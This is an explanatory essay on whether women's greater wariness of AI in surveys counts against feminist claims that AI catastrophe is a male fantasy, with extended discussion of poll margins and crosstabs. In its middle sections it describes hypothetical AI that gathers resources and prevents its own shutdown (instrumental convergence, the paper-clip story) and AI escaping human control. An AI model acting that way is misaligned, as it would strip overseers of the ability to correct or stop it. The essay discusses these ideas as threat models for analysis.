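# Do women's worries about AI count against the claim that AI catastrophe is a male fantasy?

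## The dispute, and how to read a gender gap in a poll

In North American surveys, women are warier of artificial intelligence (AI) than men are. The people who build the most advanced AI systems are mostly men, and so are those who warn that such systems may one day escape human control and cause a disaster. Some feminist critics regard those warnings as a male fantasy, a story men tell about themselves and mistake for a forecast. People on both sides of the dispute cite survey results and head counts, often without asking how much either can prove.

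The warnings mostly concern systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Researchers disagree about what qualifies. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposed scoring AI from 0% to 100% using the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human cognition is not itself general.

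Superintelligence, a more distant prospect, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, defines it slightly less strictly, as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The institute wants a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. When the call for a ban came out in October 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed signatories ranging from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon.

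A catastrophe narrative is an account, true or not, in which advanced AI escapes human control and kills, disempowers or permanently harms humanity. The best-known short version is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023), whose signatories asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other versions stop short of extinction. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition and adds that loss of control could permanently marginalize humanity without killing anyone.

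People inside the AI companies say such things openly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team (alignment is the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), publicly agreed. Fortune (2026) quoted Hubinger's estimate that the chance is more than 10% within the next decade. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reported that by December Senator Bernie Sanders was telling the US Senate that AI might escape human control and threaten humanity's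 existence.

### Two facts and what they leave open

The male-fantasy claim is that catastrophe narratives express masculine wishes, fears or self-images rather than a sound judgment of risk. Some versions are about who tells the stories, and others are about whether the stories are false. Kielos-Marçal (2024), in *Why men shouldn’t control artificial intelligence*, argues that the fear is projection, and that powerful men expect a superintelligent machine to dominate everyone because they would do so in its place.

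Those who reject the claim that AI catastrophe is a male fantasy can point to women's answers in surveys. *The gender gap in AI* (2026), from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports that women consistently view AI more negatively than men across its surveys. Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk* describes the same pattern among about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada. Critics of the claim can argue that if catastrophe were a male fantasy, it would be odd for women to worry more than men. Those who accept the claim can respond that men dominate positions of power in technology, as Northeastern Global News noted, and that most of the people who warn of catastrophe are men.

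A poll that finds women worried about AI doesn't show that they fear catastrophe, because people worry about AI for many reasons. Pew asked whether the impact of AI over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, and a woman who expects to lose her job to a chatbot can answer "negative" without ever having thought about extinction. A woman who agrees entirely with the critics can give the same answer, since Kielos-Marçal's essay itself treats privacy violations, biased decision-making systems and mass surveillance as serious problems. Even if a poll found that women feared extinction itself more than men did, critics could still reply that women had picked up the fear from films and newspapers written by men.

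Counting how many of the people who warn about AI are men raises a different problem. Most people in computing are men, so most people with the technical background to spot a danger in AI would be men even if the danger were real. Most engineers who think the danger is nonsense are men for the same reason. We would therefore expect a mostly male group of warners whether or not the warnings are sound, so the group's gender makeup gives no reason to prefer either answer. It does bear on the narrower question of whose experience shaped the stories.

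### The size of a gap and its margin of error

Much of the evidence comes from crosstabs, which are tables that split a poll's answers by group, such as gender or age. As a made-up example, suppose a pollster asks 500 men and 500 women whether AI worries them and gets the following answers.

| Answer | Men (500) | Women (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 50% | 60% |
| Not worried | 40% | 25% |
| Not sure | 10% | 15% |

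The gender gap in worry is the difference between the two shares, 60% of women and 50% of men, which is 10 percentage points. A newspaper could correctly describe the same answers by saying that women are 20% more likely to worry than men, since 60 is a fifth more than 50.

Another thousand people would have answered a little differently, so the gap has a margin of error. For a share *p* among *n* people picked at random, the variance (the square of the standard error, which measures the typical size of a chance miss) is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The men and the women are separate samples, so their variances add, and the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum:

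√(0.5 × 0.5/500 + 0.6 × 0.4/500) = √0.00098 ≈ 0.031

The standard error of the gap is about 3.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives 10 ± 6 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 16 points. If the pollster repeated the poll many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true gap.

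Real polls are somewhat less precise because of weighting. If too few young men without degrees respond, the pollster counts each one who did as two or three people. That corrects the mix but makes the result depend more on a few people's answers. Weighting multiplies the variance by a factor called the design effect. With a design effect of 1.8, the standard error is multiplied by √1.8, or about 1.34, and the interval widens to 10 ± 8 points. The 500 women then provide about as much information as 278 unweighted ones.

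Polls usually print a margin of error only for the whole sample. When men and women each make up half of the sample, the margin on the gap between them is about twice the printed figure. In a poll of 1,000 people with a printed margin of 3 points, a gender gap can therefore be distinguished from zero only if it is larger than about 6 points. Larger samples reduce the margin, but slowly. Pew's February 2026 survey had 5,119 respondents, and a sample that large would cut the example's margin from ± 8 points to a little under ± 4.

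Comparing two gaps takes even more data because their uncertainties combine. Suppose one poll of 1,000 people finds a 10-point gap on general worry and another of the same size finds a 5-point gap on extinction. The difference between the gaps is 5 ± 9 points before allowing for weighting, which is too uncertain to show that the gap is smaller for extinction.

### Who answers

This arithmetic assumes that chance decided who was in the sample, which is roughly true of a probability sample. The probability panels examined in Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* start from random draws of US postal addresses, and the pollster writes to each household and invites someone to join. The pollster knows the chance that someone is invited but not the chance that they accept, so even these panels contain too many civically minded people.

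Pollsters recruit volunteers for opt-in panels through advertisements and reward sites, then weight the sample to resemble the population. For an April 2023 poll about AI and human extinction, the polling company YouGov said it matched panel members to a random sample from a large census survey, then weighted them by traits including gender, age, race, education and voting record. Weighting can correct imbalances only in the traits it uses. YouGov did not weight by use of AI tools, and in the same poll frequent users were much more concerned about extinction than people who never used the tools.

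Pew tested both methods in 2021 by putting the same questions to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, nearly 30,000 adults in all, and checking the answers against 28 official benchmarks. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, the opt-in error reached 11.2 points. Pew attributed much of this error to "bogus respondents", who click "yes" to everything. In the opt-in samples, 8% of people answered yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability panels.

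Such respondents can distort a poll's results, as a notorious case shows. In December 2023, a joint poll by The Economist and YouGov suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) judged the result almost certainly wrong. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* reports that when Pew asked its probability panel about the Holocaust a few months later, very few young people denied it.

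How much careless answers distort a gender gap depends on how evenly they are spread between men and women. Suppose 8% of the men and 8% of the women in the invented poll say "worried" without reading the question, while the rest divide 50% and 60% as before. The shares rise to 54% and 63%, so the gap shrinks only slightly. If instead 12% of respondents who say they are men and 4% of those who say they are women answer this way, the shares become 56% and about 62%, and nearly half of the gap disappears. An opt-in poll can be badly wrong about how many people worry and still roughly right about the gap, but only if its errors fall evenly on men and women. The printed margin of error does not show whether they do.

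### What the question asks

Small changes in wording can change answers a lot. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. The order of questions also matters: in December 2008, 88% of respondents were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when the interviewer had just asked about President Bush, compared with 78% otherwise.

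Poll answers about AI have sometimes depended less on how the question is asked. YouGov rewrote its extinction poll in 2023 after readers complained that the earlier questions had primed people to be afraid. It moved the question about pausing AI development to the end and listed AI among nine possible causes of human extinction, and the level of concern hardly changed. Support for a pause was 57% with a neutral wording, 61% with one that cited only the worried technology leaders, and 60% with one that also cited their critics. Those tests covered the public as a whole. The gender gap changes only if a wording affects men and women differently, which can happen even when the overall figure stays the same. To detect this, a pollster has to assign the wordings at random and publish the results for men and women separately.

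Agreement bias, also called acquiescence bias, is the tendency to agree with any statement offered, and it could produce a gender gap by itself. Pew's guide notes that less educated and less informed respondents are more prone to it. The problem is well known in research on false beliefs, as in the paper *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions*. Fewer women than men tell Pew that they have heard a lot about AI. If people who have heard less agree more readily, women will agree somewhat more often with a statement such as "AI threatens humanity" for a reason unrelated to fear. Pollsters can test for this by giving half of the sample the opposite statement, that AI poses no threat. If women agree with that one more often too, the gap is partly an artefact. A better method is to show everyone both statements and ask them to choose.

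The "not sure" answers are the first thing to look at in the table, because women often give more of them than men do. When Pew asked people how AI would affect them personally, 22% of women and 16% of men said they were not sure. In the invented poll, the figures are 15% and 10%. If a pollster drops those people, 71% of the remaining women and 56% of the remaining men are worried, and the gap grows from 10 points to 15. If the pollster never offers the option, undecided people have to pick a side, and the gap depends on which side they pick. It would vanish if every undecided man chose "worried" and every undecided woman chose "not worried", and it would be 25 points if they did the reverse. Neither extreme is likely, but two polls that treat the undecided differently can disagree by several points even when the people they reached hold the same opinions.

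### Only two columns

Most published crosstabs, including Pew's, give figures only for men and women. They omit non-binary people, usually because the sample has too few to report. If ten people in a sample of 1,000 were non-binary, the margin of error on their answers would be about 31 points in either direction. Where a pollster counts transgender men and women by the gender they report, their answers are included in the figures for men and women and can't be separated out.

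In the invented poll, 250 men and 300 women are worried, so men make up 45% of the worried people. A quarter of the women are not worried at all. The table cannot show whether the gap exists across the whole population or comes from one group, such as older men or women with small children. Splitting each column by age would help, but a subgroup of 100 women has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points before weighting.

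The male-fantasy claim also concerns more than gender. Kielos-Marçal writes of a "patriarchal imagination", a way of thinking about power that some women may share and some men may not. A poll that records only respondents' gender does not measure this. A pollster would have to ask people how they think about dominance and competition, then check whether those answers correlate with fear of AI among men and among women separately.

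## What the male-fantasy claim says and what it predicts

Critics have made the male-fantasy claim in magazine essays, a memoir and academic papers. No single text sets it out in full, and the critics disagree about what men fear. Kielos-Marçal's March 2024 essay in the New Statesman covers more of the arguments than most.

### Kielos-Marçal's argument

Kielos-Marçal starts from science fiction, which she thinks has shaped ideas about AI more than ideas about any other technology, and asks whose plots these are. One of her examples is a November 2023 conversation between Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. Musk mentioned killer robots, and Sunak took comfort that the ones in films had an off switch. Another is a story that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, in which an AI given the task of making paper clips redesigns itself to work more efficiently. It then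 wipes out civilisation and covers the Earth with paper clips to maximise output.

She first claims that men such as Musk are projecting, attributing to the machine their own urge to conquer and disregard for the consequences. She infers this from the resemblance between the imagined machine and the men. She offers no evidence about how Musk or anyone else came to have the fear, and the resemblance could have other causes.

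Next she extends the charge from a few men to a way of thinking, the "patriarchal imagination," which treats every relationship as one of domination. People who think this way can picture AI only as humanity's servant or its master. Kielos-Marçal thinks this spoils the debate about regulation. If AI is a servant, governments can leave Silicon Valley alone to profit from it, and if it is becoming a master, they should ban it or nearly ban it. Neither picture helps officials write rules for products already on sale. She also complains that focusing on capabilities AI doesn't yet have leaves fewer enforceable limits on the AI people already use.

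Her third step is about technology in general. In the popular picture of human progress, technology begins when a male ape turns a sharp stick into a spear. People who believe this will expect new technology to conquer, and will fear that machines are about to do to us what we have done to others. Kielos-Marçal cites the novelist Ursula Le Guin, who doubted that the spear came first, and writes that archaeologists and anthropologists increasingly believe women invented sharpened sticks to gather food and hunters adapted them later. If so, technology is not violent by nature. But we can learn little about AI from this history, because a digging stick can still be used as a spear, and how dangerous a machine is depends on what it can do and what its makers have trained it to pursue.

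She concludes that patriarchy has described itself and is now "screaming in fear of its own reflection". She still accepts that large language models may well be intelligent, and even conscious in some way, but she expects their intelligence to be different from ours. She compares it with a dolphin's sonar and with the mimosa, a plant that can learn and remember. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will behave like an ambitious man, but a weaker reason to think it will be safe, since an unfamiliar kind of mind could be dangerous in ways we don't expect.

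### Whether the machine has to want power

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the projection argument without drawing on feminist theory. *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Shermer, 2017) quotes his 2015 remark that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker also suggested there that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", solving problems without any desire to dominate.

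Pinker gives the reasoning behind the remark in a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal and doesn't supply the goal. On his account, human reasoning comes with a drive to beat rivals and amass resources because natural selection is a competition. Engineers who build a reasoning machine don't need to add that drive.

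This works well against films like *The Terminator*, in which the machines are enemies, but less well against the paper-clip story. Kielos-Marçal herself observes that the machines in current nightmares "don't really intend to kill us", and that the destruction follows from a system people set up themselves. Those who warn of catastrophe call the mechanism instrumental convergence, which O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, summarises as the idea that an AI will pursue power and resources whatever final goal it has, with few exceptions. A paper-clip machine needs metal and electricity, and it will make fewer paper clips if someone switches it off. It therefore has reason to gather those resources and prevent a shutdown, even without any desire to rule people. On an online forum, readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected on these grounds that Pinker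 had not understood the other side's argument.

Pinker argues that the paper-clip story refutes itself. It requires engineers who are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can rearrange matter but can't work out what its makers meant. A defender of the story can reply with Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and goals. If intelligence doesn't supply goals, a machine could understand exactly what its makers meant and still pursue something else. People who warn of AI catastrophe call this independence the orthogonality thesis, so Pinker shares a premise with them. They disagree about how likely engineers are to instil the wrong goal and fail to notice, and the psychology of men who fear AI doesn't help to answer that question.

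### Other accounts of what men fear

In the most developed scholarly account, *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), Cave argues that a culture that has taught for centuries that the cleverest should rule will readily expect cleverer machines to enslave it. He traces how intelligence has been used to justify power. Aristotle held that people with superior reason were natural masters and people who lacked it natural slaves. European colonisers reasoned similarly about the peoples they conquered. In the 1920s the American psychologist Carl Brigham used the US Army's intelligence tests from the First World War to rank races, and later admitted that the analysis was baseless.

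The AI researcher Kate Crawford observed that affluent white men are the loudest voices on superintelligence, and Cave then offers an explanation. Such men have long justified their position by claiming superior intelligence, so they have the most to lose to something smarter. They must either yield to the machines or give up the idea that intelligence confers a right to rule. People outside this elite "might be less concerned", because others who claim to be superior already oppress them. The history is well documented, but Cave presents its link to present-day fears as a hypothesis and does not say that the danger is unreal.

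McCorduck (2020), in *Panic and Privilege*, offers a similar diagnosis. She had known founders of AI research since 1960, and wrote about the burst of alarmed books and articles that appeared in the mid-2010s. She thought their authors were privileged men who had "always been the smartest one on the block" and now felt threatened, and that very few women responded in the same way. This is a well-informed impression, but she gives no count to support it. She also describes a woman with a different worry. When the physician Louise Aronson suggested that robot carers might be good for elderly people, the sociologist Sherry Turkle objected that such machines only simulate caring.

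McCorduck borrows another argument from film criticism. In 1975 Laura Mulvey described the "male gaze", the tendency of films to take a man's point of view and keep women passive. McCorduck found that she could replace "women" with "AI" in many of Mulvey's sentences. On this reading, men want AI to remain an obedient object and are frightened that it might act for itself. Popular culture gives this reading some support. In an essay on robots in art, Cross points out that the robot who leads the revolt in the 1927 film *Metropolis* has a woman's face.

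Men who warn of AI catastrophe may be acting on a wish as well as a fear. A New Statesman essay (2023), published just after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, argued that men such as Musk and Sunak want to play the superhero. It cited Sunak's lightsaber collection, Musk's ten-second appearance in *Iron Man 2*, and a poem on Bostrom's website in which colleagues are tweedy dons by day and caped heroes by night. The lightsabers are weak evidence, since many people like *Star Wars* and never warn about AI. The poem is more relevant because it describes the people the claim is about, though it may be a joke.

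*Imagining Techno-Transcendence* (Hoyle, 2024), a doctoral thesis in cultural and gender studies, examines transhumanists' hopes of using technology to extend human life or leave the body behind. Hoyle argues that the future they imagine looks genderless but reproduces the masculine ideals of white, able-bodied men. Because the thesis is about hopes rather than fears, it bears on catastrophe narratives only indirectly, through the overlap between transhumanists and people who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or similarly permanent ruin). According to *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), transhumanism is one of three belief systems that dominate the academic study of existential risk.

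These accounts are hard to reconcile because they disagree about what the machine represents and who should fear it most. For Pinker and Kielos-Marçal it resembles a domineering man, for McCorduck it takes the place a woman used to hold, for Cave it is a cleverer rival, and for the New Statesman it is the villain that a hero needs. Pinker's and Kielos-Marçal's view implies that domineering men should fear AI most, while Cave's implies that it should be people whose standing depends on being clever, who might include some women professors. A researcher could measure such traits and see which go with fear of AI, but Cave, McCorduck and Kielos-Marçal offer no such measurements.

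### The same criticisms without gender

Other critics find much the same faults in catastrophe narratives but blame something other than masculinity. An essay in Asia Times attributes the error to Western philosophy since Descartes, which treats intelligence as a private property of an individual mind. According to the essay, people who think this way infer goals from intelligence, a will from goals, and domination from a will. Human-IST (2026), summarising a review of academic work on existential risk from AI, reports that many authors credit machines with human traits. This is also a charge of projection, but the projected traits are not specifically male.

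Other writers explain the fears by politics or money. In *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, Malik (2024) argues that a fear of democracy lies beneath existential fears of AI. The Observer newspaper published the piece two days before Kielos-Marçal's essay appeared, under a headline that accused technology companies of stirring up the fears to evade scrutiny. In December 2025, O'Sullivan argued that companies warn of superintelligence because the warnings make them look indispensable and justify enormous valuations.

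These critics are all explaining the same books and speeches, so rereading them won't show who is right, but comparing groups of people might. If Western philosophy is the source of talk of AI catastrophe, fear of AI should differ more between countries than between men and women. If profit is the source, people with a financial stake in AI companies should raise the alarm more often than academics who have none. If masculinity is the source, gender should still make a difference after researchers control for nationality, profession and financial interest.

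### Five versions of the claim

Critics who call AI catastrophe a male fantasy may mean any of five things:

- Authorship: men wrote the catastrophe narratives.
- Origin: masculine psychology or culture produced them.
- Appeal: they persuade men more than women.
- Neglect: they crowd out harms that fall on women.
- Falsity: the danger they describe is unreal.

None of these claims implies the others. Men could have written the stories for reasons unrelated to masculinity, such as holding most of the jobs in computing. A story that began as a projection could persuade women more than men. Someone who thinks the danger is real can still object that it takes up too much of the news.

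Writers combine the versions in different ways. Kielos-Marçal holds the authorship, origin and neglect versions. She leans towards falsity when she calls the harm hypothetical, but she gives no technical argument for it. Cave holds the origin version and suggests the appeal version. The 2023 New Statesman essay combines origin with neglect. It accepts that the fear of doom may be legitimate, but also calls the scenarios so theoretical as to be fantasy. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues for something close to falsity alone. It disputes two 2025 publications that predicted the destruction or obsolescence of humanity, and it does not mention their authors' gender.

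Crawford gave an early statement of the neglect version. In a passage quoted in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017), Crawford wrote that an "artificially intelligent apex predator" may be the greatest risk for affluent white men, but that for people who already face marginalisation or bias "the threats are here". Routledge's *The Impact of Men's Domination of AI and Deepfake Technology* describes one such harm, in which men use AI to make explicit images of anyone who has ever appeared in a photograph or video, and others then trade and alter them. Undark's article accepted that critics like Crawford had a point, but said they had not addressed what worries Bostrom.

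To show that catastrophe narratives crowd out present harms, a critic needs evidence that attention or money has moved, not just that those harms are serious. O'Sullivan cites laws and agencies. For example, the British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce to study extreme risks, while protections for workers under algorithmic surveillance still depend on legislation that O'Sullivan considers inadequate. This is suggestive, but O'Sullivan doesn't show that ministers would have done more for workers if nobody had warned them about superintelligence. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes the same complaint without mentioning gender, calling existential risk a "wishful worry" that overshadows urgent problems.

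The table shows what each version predicts. The membership counts cover the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders, campaigners and forum members who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI.

| Version | What it predicts about surveys or membership counts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Men make up most of the influential authors and most of the AI safety community. | Women wrote a large share of the influential works. |
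| Origin | Among equally qualified experts, more men than women expect catastrophe. Men who score high on dominance, or on whichever trait the critic blames, expect it most. | Women and men with the same expertise give similar estimates. Those who warn are no more domineering than those who don't. |
| Appeal | In the general public, more men than women believe in or fear catastrophe, and the stories change more men's minds. | Women fear extinction or loss of control as much as men do, or more, and the stories move them as much. |
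| Neglect | No particular gender gap in fear. Where catastrophe gets more attention, harms to women get less. | Concern and funding for present harms hold steady or grow as attention to catastrophe grows. |
| Falsity | Nothing. | Technical evidence that advanced AI could escape control and do permanent harm. |

The authorship version is the easiest to check and the least informative. Nobody in the dispute denies that most of the authors are men, although Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*, the best-known older story about a creation that turns on its maker. The origin version needs more evidence than a male majority, which would exist anyway because most people in computing are men. Men would have to make up a larger share of those who warn about the danger than of equally qualified people who dismiss it.

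### Why only the appeal version predicts a poll result

Opinion polls bear directly only on the appeal version. The authorship version is about a small number of writers. The origin version is about how those writers came by their ideas, and it predicts something about the public only if ordinary men share the writers' psychology. Crowding out could happen entirely inside ministries and foundations while public opinion stayed the same. Falsity depends on how machines behave, regardless of what people think of them. Women's worries can therefore count only against the appeal version, or against the origin version with the added assumption about ordinary men.

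Some critics do assert the appeal version. DAME's *The Unbearable White Maleness of AI*, an essay published in the months after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, describes men, and white men above all, as "particularly susceptible" to the idea of AI. According to the essay, whether they shout from terror or excitement, they assume that AI is something to conquer or surrender to. This makes the claim hard to test. If fear and enthusiasm both count as susceptibility, a poll supports the claim whether it finds men more frightened or more hopeful than women. For the results to be able to prove the appeal version wrong, a critic has to specify beforehand that it is about belief in catastrophe or fear of it.

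It also matters which men the critic has in mind. Cave, Crawford and DAME all write about white men, and Cave and Crawford specify affluent ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that such men make up 15% of all men, that half of them fear extinction from AI, and that 30% of everyone else does. The share among all men is then

0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30% = 33%

compared with 30% among women. In a poll of 1,000 people, a gap of 3 points is well within the margin of error. If women also gave more worried answers to every question about AI, by 8 points say, 38% of women and 33% of men would report the fear. A newspaper would announce that women fear extinction more, and the critics would still be right about affluent white men.

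A better test would compare those men with other men. A poll with 500 men would include about 75 of them, and the difference between their 50% and the other men's 30% would be 20 ± 12 points before weighting, which is a wide interval but excludes zero. Testing Cave's argument requires this comparison, which readers can't make when pollsters publish only one column for men and one for women.

A poll taken on one day measures how many people are afraid, but not what made them afraid. To find out whether catastrophe narratives persuade men more than women, a researcher could show such a narrative to a randomly chosen half of the men and half of the women, then compare their answers with those of the people who saw nothing. Suppose 45% of the men who read the narrative fear extinction, compared with 30% of the men who didn't, while the figures for women are 45% and 40%. The narrative raised fear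 by 15 points among men and 5 among women, so its effect on men was 10 points larger, even though women were more afraid than men without it and equally afraid with it.

Researchers who have only ordinary polls can make a rougher comparison, between the gender gap on extinction and the gap on other worries about AI. If women are 10 points more worried about AI in general but no more worried than men about extinction, catastrophe may have a particular appeal to men. If women are more worried about extinction by the same margin as about everything else, that counts against the appeal version, at least as a claim about men in general. People would readily have counted it as support for that version if women had been less afraid of extinction than men, so the opposite result has to count against it.

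### The hoax paper

People who dismiss the male-fantasy claim can point to a parody, *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*. Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose wrote it under the name of an invented scholar, "Stephanie Moore", for their Grievance Studies project, in which they sent journals papers they considered absurd. In the hoaxers' own summary, it argues that AI is dangerous because men program it with masculinist and imperialist data, and that straight white men know this and fear the machines will subordinate them as they have subordinated others. Its proposed remedy is to program AI with "plural and irrationalist knowledges" and put it in charge of humanity.

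The hoaxers say the paper had passed a first round of review at the journal *Feminist Theory* and was awaiting a decision when their project ended. They say the reviewers asked them only to shorten it and follow the journal's house style. They meant the paper to show that journals will publish incoherent theory if it treats whiteness, maleness and science as oppressive, but this journal had not accepted it.

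Even if *Feminist Theory* had accepted the hoax paper, that would have shown only that one paper's reviewers failed to spot an insincere argument, which is weak evidence about reviewing. To show that feminist journals are easier to fool than others, the hoaxers would have had to send equally hollow papers to journals in other fields and compare the results. The hoax also couldn't show why men fear AI or whether women fear it less, because Boghossian and colleagues chose their argument for how it would sound to reviewers and collected no data on either question. A parody on a similar theme doesn't weaken Cave's history of intelligence or Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals.

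The parody also works poorly as a criticism of people who think the danger is imaginary, because "Stephanie Moore" thinks it is real. The paper cites Bostrom and other researchers on superintelligence, accepts that it could arrive this century, and predicts a nightmare if men build it in their own image.

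## Measuring general worry about AI among women and men

To find out whether catastrophe especially appeals to men, a researcher first needs to know how much more women worry about AI in general. The best recent US figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew surveyed 5,119 adults on its probability panel in February and published the results in June.

### What men and women expect from AI

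The table shows how men and women answered Pew Research Center's question about AI's impact on society and on themselves over the next 20 years.

| Expected impact | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society: positive | 22% | 11% | −11 |
| Society: negative | 36% | 43% | +7 |
| Society: equally positive and negative | 30% | 31% | +1 |
| Society: not sure | 12% | 15% | +3 |
| Oneself: positive | 29% | 17% | −12 |
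| Oneself: negative | 27% | 33% | +6 |
| Oneself: equally positive and negative | 27% | 27% | 0 |
| Oneself: not sure | 16% | 22% | +6 |

When asked about AI's effects on society and on their own lives, women differed from men more in lacking optimism than in expecting harm. They were half as likely as men to expect AI to do society good, but only about a fifth more likely to expect it to do harm. Even among men, far more expected AI to hurt society than to help it.

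Gaps this size are very unlikely to be chance. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports on a June 2025 Pew survey with almost as many respondents. Its margins of error, after weighting, are 2.4 points for men and 2.1 for women. The margin on the gap is therefore about √(2.4² + 2.1²), or 3.2 points, and smaller for answers that few people choose.

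The difference between the two gaps is less certain. For effects on society, it is 11 − 7 = 4 points. This also has a margin of about 3 points, because it equals the difference between the 58% of men and the 54% of women who gave either a positive or a negative answer. For personal effects, the difference is 6 points, again give or take 3. Women probably trail men in optimism by more than they exceed them in expecting harm, but not by much.

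Some of the contrast comes from people who answered "not sure." Without them, the gap between men and women in negative expectations is nearly as large as the gap in positive ones. For society, 25% of men and 13% of women expected a positive effect, a gap of 12 points, while 41% of men and 51% of women expected a negative one, a gap of 10 points. For personal effects, the gaps were about 13 and 10 points.

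Pew also found that 68% of women said AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 58% of men. Men were more likely to call the pace about right (23% to 14%), and hardly anyone of either gender thought it too slow. The question measures caution better than fear, because someone can want AI to slow down without expecting a bad outcome.

### Two other American polls

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,122 US adult citizens from an opt-in panel, seems to show the lack of optimism even more clearly. In August 2025, 37% of men and 28% of women expected AI to have positive effects on society, but almost equal shares expected negative effects (44% of men and 46% of women). One in five of each gender chose "very negative". More women than men said the effects would be neither positive nor negative (20% to 13%).

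The sample is too small to measure these gaps precisely. The spread of YouGov's weights implies a design effect of about 1.8, so the gap in positive answers is 9 ± 7 points and the gap in negative answers is 2 ± 8. The second interval includes both zero and the 7 points that Pew found. Both gaps were small when YouGov asked about effects on people's own lives. 36% of men and 31% of women gave positive answers, while 30% of men and 33% of women gave negative ones.

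People can lack optimism about AI because they doubt it will become very capable. The YouGov answers give little sign that this explains the women's view. Similar shares of women (44%) and men (43%) expected that in ten years AI would be able to create software better than professionals do. Fewer women (28%) than men (35%) expected it to be better than doctors at diagnosis, but that difference is within the margin of error.

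The AI Policy Institute, a US research and polling group, got a very different result in June 2026 when it asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels whether they were more excited about growth in AI or more concerned about the risks. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports that 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned, a gap of 18 points with a margin of error of about 8. The gap in excitement was 10 points, with 24% of men and 14% of women more excited. The larger gap in concern counts against the idea that women mainly lack optimism.

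The whole gap between women and men comes from the strongest answer, "mostly concerned", which 44% of women and 23% of men chose. Slightly more men than women were "somewhat concerned", by 24% to 21%. Reporting only the combined figure would hide how much more intense the women's concern was.

The order of the poll's questions could have inflated that gap. The excited-or-concerned question was number 24, and by then respondents had read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and the risk of losing control of AI. Those earlier questions could have made everyone more anxious, but they would have widened the gap only if they affected women more than men. The institute could have tested this by asking some respondents the excited-or-concerned question first, but it didn't.

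Age divided these voters more than gender did. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), concern rose from 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. Women made up 61% of the oldest group but only 41% of those aged 35 to 49. If men and women of the same age were equally concerned, this difference in ages would still produce a gap of roughly 3 points between women and men. Age therefore leaves about 15 points of the 18-point gap unexplained.

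### Feelings and forecasts

Pew's probability panel also shows a larger gap between women and men in concern (10 points) than in excitement (5 points). In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues found that the increased use of AI in daily life made 55% of women and 45% of men more concerned than excited. Only 8% of women and 13% of men were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt both equally.

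| Poll and question | Favourable: men, women | Gap | Unfavourable: men, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026: effect on society | 22%, 11% | 11 | 36%, 43% | 7 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026: effect on oneself | 29%, 17% | 12 | 27%, 33% | 6 |
| YouGov, August 2025: effect on society | 37%, 28% | 9 | 44%, 46% | 2 |
| YouGov, August 2025: effect on oneself | 36%, 31% | 5 | 30%, 33% | 3 |
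| Kennedy and colleagues, June 2025: excited or concerned | 13%, 8% | 5 | 45%, 55% | 10 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: excited or concerned | 24%, 14% | 10 | 47%, 65% | 18 |

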